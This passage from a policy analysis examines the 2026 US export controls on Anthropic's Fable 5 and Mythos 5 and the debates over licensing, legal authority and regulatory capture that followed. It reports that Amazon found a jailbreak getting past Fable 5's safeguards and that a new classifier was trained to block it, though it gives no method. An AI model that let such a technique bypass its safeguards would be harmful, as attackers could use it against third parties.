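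Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what any defender would ask. She considered the government's reaction far out of proportion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no jailbreak, but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

On this evidence, Amazon had shown that Fable 5 would do something its safeguards should have blocked, but not that an attacker would gain anything over existing tools. The comparison with existing tools matters most for a ban, and the evidence on it is one-sided, since Anthropic ran the comparison and gave Moussouris the report.

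### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say that every current model is vulnerable to some jailbreak, so no developer could have met that demand.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to approved organizations and their foreign employees. The approved list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick wrote in his letter that the department had assessed the "diversion risks", or the chance of the technology ending up in the wrong hands, and found suitable safeguards in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).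 On June 30, 18 days after imposing the controls, the department lifted those that remained. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The repair gives some support to the officials' complaint that Anthropic could have done more when they first called, but not to the 90-minute deadline, because it took far longer.

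Anthropic also promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these commitments helped check anyone's nationality, yet foreigners regained access to Fable 5 on July 1 along with everyone else. Whatever its intended purpose, the rule about foreigners had mainly served to take the model off the market.

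### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities. At the government's request, it released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the models to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress quotes that report as evidence that approval had become normal practice.

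OpenAI received no directive and could lawfully have refused the request, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's newest models within a day. The delay lasted only 12 days.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for, but declined to publish it. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, but its customers, its competitors and the public don't know where the threshold lies, what the tests involve, or what happens if a developer refuses. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for answers.

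### Does "licensing" describe this?

Under a license, releasing a model without permission is unlawful. The events of 2026 mostly fail that test.

| Event | Could the developer lawfully refuse? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Spring request on access to Mythos Preview | Yes | Anthropic submitted a list of new partners, and officials approved it |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Yes | Agencies designed a voluntary framework |
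| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | No | Commerce lifted it on June 30, after new safeguards and promises |
| Request on GPT-5.6, June | Yes | The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8 |
| August framework | Yes, officially | The text remains unpublished |

Only the June 12 directive created a legal requirement, which the Commerce Department itself called a license. It was unusual for a license because it applied to two models already on sale. The government acted first, as it would with a blocking power, but it did not have to prove its case to anyone. Anthropic then had to persuade the department, as a license applicant would.

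The argument that this amounts to de facto licensing depends on taking the events together. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the administration now determines which standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. An anonymous source put it more bluntly to Axios: "Companies will not screw with the White House." An administration official also told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, which sounds more like a standing rule than a response to one jailbreak.

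Several points count against the label. The same official said that the administration did not regard other existing models as security threats, since they fell short of Mythos, so most developers faced no approval. The only compulsory measure lasted 18 days. Companies may also have good reasons to cooperate, such as free testing by government experts. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early testing in May, before anyone had threatened them. A licensing system also normally has applications, criteria and formal decisions, and outsiders have seen none of these.

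The best evidence of whether companies needed approval is what happened when one refused. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and when it declined, it received a binding order the same day. OpenAI complied and got its clearance. Two cases make it hard to be sure of a pattern, but a sensible executive would assume that permission was necessary. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the situation for the most capable American models between June 12 and July 8. Whether it still fits depends largely on a framework that the public can't read.

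### The legal basis

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a license if an item might otherwise reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

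The department often sends private letters of this kind to chip companies about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no precedent for one that covered every foreigner. A rule about Chinese and Russian spies is a strange basis for cutting off people from countries such as Canada.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. When somebody in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay in a data center and only the answer is sent back. The law does treat an American company's handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the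 department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none.

The department could answer that access allows distillation, in which a competitor sends a model vast numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the distillation argument weak because the rules on deemed exports already leave out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

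Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), they asked, among other things, whether he had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none.

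No court had ruled on the controls when they ended. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to decide. The export statute exempts the department's decisions from much of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a challenger mostly has to show that an order goes beyond the statute or violates the Constitution.

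### What the Constitution would allow

A better statute could fix most of these defects, but no statute can override the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must bear the burden of proof, may delay a film only briefly, and must get a prompt court decision.

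A federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to software in *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), holding that the licensing rules for exporting encryption source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision, so *Bernstein* is more a warning to lawmakers than a binding precedent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

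How far this protects a frontier model is unsettled. A developer that publishes an open-weight model with its code looks a lot like the programmer in *Bernstein*. A hosted model that breaks into a hospital's computers is doing something closer to burglary than to publishing. A narrow rule against that ability would probably survive in court, but a rule that let officials refuse a model because they disliked its answers probably would not. Such refusals are a realistic danger, because Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI", and the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content before allowing its release.

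### Two lessons from one summer

Supporters of a statute think these events show the harm of having no rules. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, thinks companies shouldn't decide alone who gets a dangerous model, but he argues that the White House was improvising, with no statute and no threshold. Even on the night it lost its models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

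Opponents see the episode as a preview of how officials will use any approval power. The government acted on a phone call from the head of a rival technology company, told the developer almost nothing, and was in a bitter dispute with that developer at the time. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, since review could let through only a few companies' models. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, is on Amazon's board. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that holding back technology would leave the United States behind because criminals ignore export rules.

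The statute's supporters have the better explanation of what went wrong in June. The missing evidence, the 90-minute deadline and the order's very broad scope all came from using a law Congress wrote for another purpose. But opponents are right that a statute would leave the same people in charge. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a company in which the president's family has invested. Officials could still do either under a licensing law, unless the law made it difficult.

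### Protections, tested against June

Supporters of a statute propose published criteria, time limits, equal treatment and court review as protections. The June case gives some idea of how each would work.

Published criteria would have helped a great deal, because officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the jailbreak was serious and had no agreed standard for judging it. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure and caused no emergency. But a scale that developers write for their own products needs outside checking. The government would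 also want to keep some of its tests secret so that developers can't train models to pass them, though it could still publish the level of ability that triggers a review. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could do roughly this under existing export rules, by listing the technical features of the models that concern it.

Time limits would have done less. The directive had no end date, which must have weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, but it lasted 18 days, while a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45. A deadline also protects developers only if they may sell the model when officials miss it. Otherwise officials can ask for more information and start again.

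Equal treatment would mean restricting every model with the same ability, or none. The four House members asked Lutnick whether he had tested other models against the same standard. If Anthropic's comparison is right, a consistent rule based on Amazon's finding would have covered at least eight more models. The government could not have recalled Kimi K2.7 from people who had already downloaded it. Officials would have had to explain why Fable 5 was different or drop the order. Requiring equal treatment is probably the most useful protection against a political grudge, because an agency would have to compare the company it dislikes with the others.

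Court review gives developers limited protection because they may be afraid to sue. Anthropic had strong legal arguments and a blocked product, and it still chose to negotiate. Bove points out that Anthropic relies heavily on federal contracts and had just filed to sell shares to the public, so open hostility with the administration could have hurt it badly. Most frontier developers are in a similar position. A rule that made the agency go to court, as *Freedman* requires of film censors, would protect a company that is afraid to sue. It would also slow the government's response in a real emergency, but Congress could reduce the delay by letting a short order take effect while the judge considers it.

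The Center for American Progress adds two checks, mandatory disclosure of any restriction and a possible override by Congress. Disclosure takes little effort, and in this case it worked even without a law. The letter became public because Bloomberg obtained it, and within days lawyers and legislators were criticizing it in detail.

### From "hoax" to auditors

Trump's public statements about AI in the autumn were mixed. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails so long as they did not leave the country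 far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

On December 3 the White House set dates for carrying out the accord, Reuters reported. The six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for settling what the auditors should check.

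The accord is much milder than a license. As described so far, it concerns how a company supervises itself, and a company with a poor audit could still release its model. It doesn't replace the August framework, which deals with individual models. A developer may therefore face two voluntary sets of rules, a public one for its organization and a secret one for its products, and the government can still use the export-control power that ended the June argument.

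### How much of this did alarm cause?

Alarm about Mythos started the process. Within weeks of the April announcement, the White House asked Anthropic to limit access, and the Center for American Progress traces the June executive order directly to the announcement. No one had yet reported a serious attack using the model, but officials had evidence beyond Anthropic's own claims. NSA staff were testing the model and were reportedly impressed by how quickly it found flaws, and the UK's AI Security Institute had confirmed much of its hacking ability. The alarm was at least partly true, though a false one might have had the same effect for a while.

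Rivalry with China explains much of the June order's urgency and form. The quarrel over the Korean company, the reported suspicion about a China-linked group and the regulation on military intelligence all concern foreign access. Rivalry was also a reason to end the order quickly. Cutting off every foreigner clashed with Trump's program for selling American AI to allies, as Axios noted in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Lutnick presented the return of Fable 5 as a gain for American leadership.

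How much politics mattered is harder to judge. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had any influence. The administration also held back GPT-5.6, although it was on much better terms with OpenAI, so hostility toward Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. Yet it asked OpenAI politely and threatened Anthropic with prosecution. The threat came after Anthropic had refused a request, which might explain the difference without any grudge. Months of bad feeling probably made both the refusal and the harsh response more likely.

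The Hugging Face break-in in July and the rise in AI-assisted attacks from September came too late to explain the events of June, but they may well have helped bring about the accord and the task force. Trump signed the accord two weeks after dismissing the fear of extinction, which suggests that hacking and competition with China influenced him more than the industry's most dramatic warnings.

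## Regulatory capture and the effect of strict rules on competition

A company that asks the government to regulate its industry may hope the rules will hurt its competitors more than itself. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of this since October 2025, when he was still the White House AI czar, and calls it regulatory capture. Economists use that term for only one of several ways firms profit from regulation, and showing that a firm has profited in any one of these ways requires different evidence.

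### How firms profit from regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A few firms each have a great deal at stake in a rule, so they hire lobbyists and follow every detail, while millions of customers each lose only a few dollars and have little reason to organize. Stigler listed four things an industry can get from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, rules against substitutes for its product, and fixed prices.

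A standard example of regulatory capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could fly which American routes. In 40 years it never approved a new major carrier, according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News. Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, wrote in his Brookings article that broadcast licenses were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but that over the years the industry got those conditions weakened or removed while keeping the licenses.

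Airwaves are scarce, and the Civil Aeronautics Board treated air routes as scarce too. A safety license for AI would not limit the number of developers, so a captured AI agency would have to keep newcomers out by making approval slow, expensive or unpredictable.

A firm can also profit from a rule that honest officials enforce exactly as Congress intended. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a large firm and its smaller rivals all sell a product for $10, and a new rule adds $1 per unit to the large firm's costs and $3 per unit to the rivals'. If the rivals cut production and the price rises to $12, the large firm earns $1 more on each unit than before, and its total profit rises as long as it doesn't lose too many sales.

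Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist for federal regulators, added a political explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because legal competitors had to close for the day, but the two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, regardless of what the bootleggers contributed in private.

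Yandle's theory is compatible with the Baptists having been right about alcohol. It is useful because it draws attention to the details of a rule, which firms with a stake in the rule often care about more than campaigners do. After 1977, for example, US law in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists got cleaner air, and the eastern mines that sold high-sulfur coal kept customers who might otherwise have switched to low-sulfur coal.

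The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), casting the executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers. Anthropic is hard to place because its leaders, as far as anyone can tell, sincerely believe regulation is needed to prevent harm, as the Baptists did, but they also own shares in a company that could profit from it.

### Sacks's charge

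In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on why people should feel some fear of AI. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought was damaging startups. A month earlier, Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, while praising the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Amodei replied to Sacks that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 was aimed at the largest companies.

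Anthropic's proposals have drawn this accusation ever since. When Amodei called for binding rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. In August the investor Gavin Baker claimed on a podcast that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the capture charge, which Kahn summarized as Anthropic using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow, putting startups and open-weight models at a disadvantage.

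In an October post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., Sacks conceded that some ideas in a draft bill by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Responding to Amodei's latest plan on November 30, he argued that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations was about a hundred times too low, because the leading models take about 10²⁷, and that smaller developers would find the costs harder to bear, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He again called the plan regulatory capture, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reported.

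To prove the charge of regulatory capture, Sacks would have to show that Anthropic wants the rules, that they burden its rivals more than they burden Anthropic, and that the public is worse off as a result.

Anthropic wants AI regulation, and has published a framework, endorsed bills and lobbied for both. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that it broke with other large technology companies over a bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. This support doesn't reveal the company's motive, because a sincerely worried company would want rules as much as one seeking an advantage over competitors. A better test is which clauses it fights for when it expects no publicity.

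To tell whether rivals would bear more of the burden, researchers would need an estimate of compliance costs for companies of different sizes and a list of who is covered. Once a law is in force, they would also need figures on prices and new entrants.

The claim that the public loses is the hardest to support, because it depends on how much harm the rules would prevent. A rule that drives two startups out of business and stops an epidemic is good for the public, even if Anthropic profits from it. If the warnings are baseless, the same rule only raises prices. Sacks therefore also has to argue that the danger is small or that the rules would do little about it.

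### What a fixed cost does to large and small companies

Amodei replied to the charge on X in August. He considered two views of regulation too simple. He wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down and ends in capture, while many other people think it restrains corporations. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with little revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models.

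Without such exemptions, Sacks would have a good point. Most compliance costs are fixed, since a risk report takes about the same work whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on evaluators, lawyers, security staff and reports, Anthropic would spend 0.015 percent of its $65 billion annual revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2 percent, a share 130 times as large.

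| Annual revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.015% | $10 million |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | $10 million |
| $500 million | 2% | $10 million |
| $80 million | 12.5% | Nothing |

The exemption removes the worst case, but it leaves a sudden jump in costs at the revenue threshold. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue gains $2 million in sales but takes on $10 million in costs. It may delay growth or sell itself to a larger company, which would increase concentration. Legislators could reduce the jump by phasing in the duties, as the FRONTIER Act partly does with its two tiers of larger companies.

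A fast-growing company may also reach the threshold before it is ready. Anthropic's revenue rose more than sevenfold in under eight months, according to Bloomberg figures that Kahn relayed. A startup with $80 million in revenue that grew as quickly would pass $500 million in the same period.

Sacks's objection to the compute threshold has some merit because computing gets cheaper. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which many startups can already afford. A bill that used only this threshold would cover more startups every year. But Anthropic's June framework also has a financial test, and a bill that kept that test would exempt most startups however cheap computing became.

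Sacks's argument implies raising the compute threshold, but by CSIS's count in May 2026, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would already have missed Anthropic. A company that wanted to burden others and avoid the rules itself could have asked for that figure. Anthropic asked for a lower one that covers its own models. CSIS's count is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that leading models take around 10²⁷ operations, and outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy while developers keep their training figures secret.

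Anthropic might not gain much from burdening small developers. If a rule drove a company with $500 million in revenue out of business and all its customers moved to Anthropic, Anthropic's revenue would rise by less than 1 percent. Its main competitors are OpenAI and Google. OpenAI could pay $10 million as easily as Anthropic could, and Google could pay it far more easily.

Delay costs much more than paperwork. In the earlier example, holding back one new Anthropic model for a month postponed about $540 million in sales, more than the small competitor earns in a year. The blocking power and the waiting period in Amodei's November plan would cost the leading developer the most, which supports his claim that the proposals slow the leaders.

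However, if a law delays all the leading companies equally, their customers have nowhere better to go, and most of the postponed sales come back later. The companies would also save money, because each could spend less on racing the others. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. In many industries, an agreement among competitors to slow down research would be illegal. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. A statute could lawfully impose a slowdown that the AI companies might not be able to agree on among themselves.

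A joint slowdown is therefore suspicious, but it isn't necessarily regulatory capture. In Gan's model of the race, the labs gain from a common rule because it reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all and also harm the public. The carmakers agreed to delay a product that made the air cleaner, and the dispute over AI is about whether the companies are asking to delay something equally beneficial.

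### Open-weight models and Nvidia's letter

Exemptions for small companies do little to protect open-weight models. The organizations that train the best ones are mostly large, and thousands of small firms that could never train one depend on their releases. Suppose a medical software company pays $300,000 a year to run an open-weight model on rented computers, and a comparable hosted model would cost it $1 million. If a new law stops the release of better open-weight models, the company eventually has to pay another $700,000 a year or fall behind, even though the law imposes no duties on it.

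Open-weight developers can test a model before release, but they cannot monitor every user or switch the model off once people have downloaded the weights. A rule that requires either therefore amounts to a ban on releasing open weights.

This issue became pressing in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Some people claimed Moonshot had distilled the model from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Bessent called distillation theft and threatened sanctions. Anthropic had already told a Senate committee that another Chinese company, Alibaba, had carried out the largest known distillation campaign against it.

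Nvidia then organized an open letter defending open weights. Masnick (2026) discussed the letter in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. The signatories argued that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of cloud services, chips and applications. They said open weights also let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. Their absence attracted so much attention that OpenAI and Google signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only major company missing.

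Anthropic said it did not want a ban on open-weight models. Masnick replied that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes them good. He thought the proposed restrictions would backfire, because developers around the world would build on Chinese models anyway and American companies would have nothing comparable to offer them. He also doubted that Fable 5 explained much of Kimi K3's ability, because it had been available too briefly.

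Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains from having many developers instead of three. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and cheap ones limit what it can charge. In August, Amodei said he favored rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. He added that openness only partly prevents the concentration of power, since running the models still takes a lot of computing power. Sacks said that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself considers it too powerful to centralize.

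The charge of regulatory capture is most plausible for rules on open-weight models. Stigler's list of the policies industries seek from the state includes rules against substitutes, and an open-weight model is the closest substitute for Claude. A revenue threshold doesn't protect it. But the safety argument is also strongest for these models, because nobody can undo a release. Legislators can partly separate safety from capture by checking which models a duty covers. A duty that applies only to models that fail a test for severe dangers is easier to defend on safety grounds, while one that applies to every open-weight model above a certain size gives Anthropic's competitors good reason to complain.

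### The leaked draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) noted that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft was genuine and called its contents "sensible policies". Sacks attacked the bill for covering too many companies. Most of the other criticism came from safety advocates, who thought it was too weak.

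*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and the draft bars other agencies and officials from suspending a model.

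Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the draft bill. To block a model, the Commerce Department would need to make its own case in court, separate from anything an evaluator had found, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

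| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a federal license | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| When a court gets involved | After the order, if the developer objects | Before any order |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

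Developers could pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could not set standards for the evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

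Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced and disputed his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. He conceded that the language overriding state law was not precise enough and promised to revise it. He also said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure a lab can shut down a model.

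Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and he compared the procedure with emergency workplace safety rules. Mowshowitz replied that under those rules, officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterward, especially since the government's only source of information from inside the company might be an evaluator chosen by the developer.

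Cimino also defended the figures of 50 people and $1 billion as coming directly from California law, though he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. This defense is weak because SB 53 uses the figures to define the risks that a company must assess and write about, while the draft uses them to decide whether the government may act at all, and also requires the risk to be imminent. The damage from the break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of both figures, so the incident alone would not have been enough for an order.

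Four months before the leak, Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless there was a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. On December 7, Amodei admitted that the company had made mistakes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that he had not read the text, that his team had exceeded its task by writing a complete document, and that the language on state laws was too broad. He maintained that Anthropic's position had not changed.

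Only the draft's compute threshold fits Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs needs expensive rules, but the draft would make audits cheap for everyone because evaluators would certify themselves and compete on price. A developer just above the revenue threshold would probably pay less under the draft than under the FRONTIER Act.

The draft supports a different accusation, that Anthropic tried to make regulation of its industry weaker than the public interest requires. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call this "corrosive capture" in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains an earlier version of the charge, that Anthropic had lobbied against strong regulation while presenting itself as devoted to safety. The draft is better evidence than a published essay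 would be, because it was confidential and contained clauses that Congress could have passed.

A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic wrote the draft with June in mind, when the Commerce Department shut down the company's newest models within hours. Hashim thinks this is where the draft came from, though he doesn't consider it an excuse. Cimino also said that the draft would leave in place the government's export controls, which the department used in June. If he is right, the draft would not have prevented another such shutdown.

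Anthropic may also have been offering a compromise to members of Congress who would accept a federal law only if it limited the states. Mowshowitz accepts that a draft bill need not contain everything its author wants, but points out that it shows what the author would settle for. Amodei's November plan is much stricter than the draft, but a revised bill would be a better guide to what the company now wants Congress to pass.

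### Evidence from privacy law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a well-studied case of a strict technology law that helped large firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracks the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the law.

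Within a week, the websites had cut their use of these suppliers for European visitors by 15 percent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

Google and Facebook had not asked for such a law, so a rule can favor large firms without anyone having captured it. Websites may have kept the big suppliers partly because those suppliers seemed legally safer, which is a different mechanism from a fixed compliance cost. Something similar could happen in AI if hospitals and banks bought only from developers that had passed a federal audit. An exempt startup would then have to pay for an audit anyway to win their business, so the exemption would help it much less than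 Amodei suggests.

The comparison is limited because the privacy law covered companies of every size, while most frontier AI proposals cover only a handful. The rise in concentration was also mostly temporary, so it is a poor basis for predicting a permanent monopoly.

### Lobbying, elections and the power to prevent a law

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. They worried less about the danger Sacks describes, that rules would be so strict only the leading companies could survive them. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, as a way companies get what they want. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten influence over academic research.

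Agenda-setting clearly applies to Anthropic. Its warnings have helped put biological weapons and escaped models ahead of issues that could also cost it money, such as copyright and bias. But the interviews show only what 17 people believed in 2024, so they can't establish how often capture has happened.

Companies and investors have spent heavily on both sides. Anthropic's federal lobbying rose from $720,000 in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, according to disclosures compiled by the research group OpenSecrets. OpenAI spent about the same amount in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million, though that covered many issues besides AI.

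The sums for elections are larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That is twice the annual compliance cost in the example above and about a fifth of Leading the Future's initial commitments.

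Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* notes that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have also donated directly to candidates. Hashim argues that opponents of federal rules have miscalculated, because every state law that passes in the meantime strengthens the safety advocates' position in Congress. If so, the leaked draft was a generous offer to the industry, since it would have overridden many of those laws in exchange for fairly mild duties.

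A company can benefit at the public's expense when a law fails to pass. If a frontier model contributes to an epidemic and no rule required its developer to test it, the developer and its investors save the cost of the tests while other people suffer the harm. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many AI companies that would have to comply with new rules or compete with companies that do, so its interest in the outcome is as clear as Anthropic's. The firm's critics have the same burden of proof as Sacks, and would have to show that the rules it opposes would have prevented more harm than they cost.

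## Fear-driven marketing and how to tell it from an honest warning

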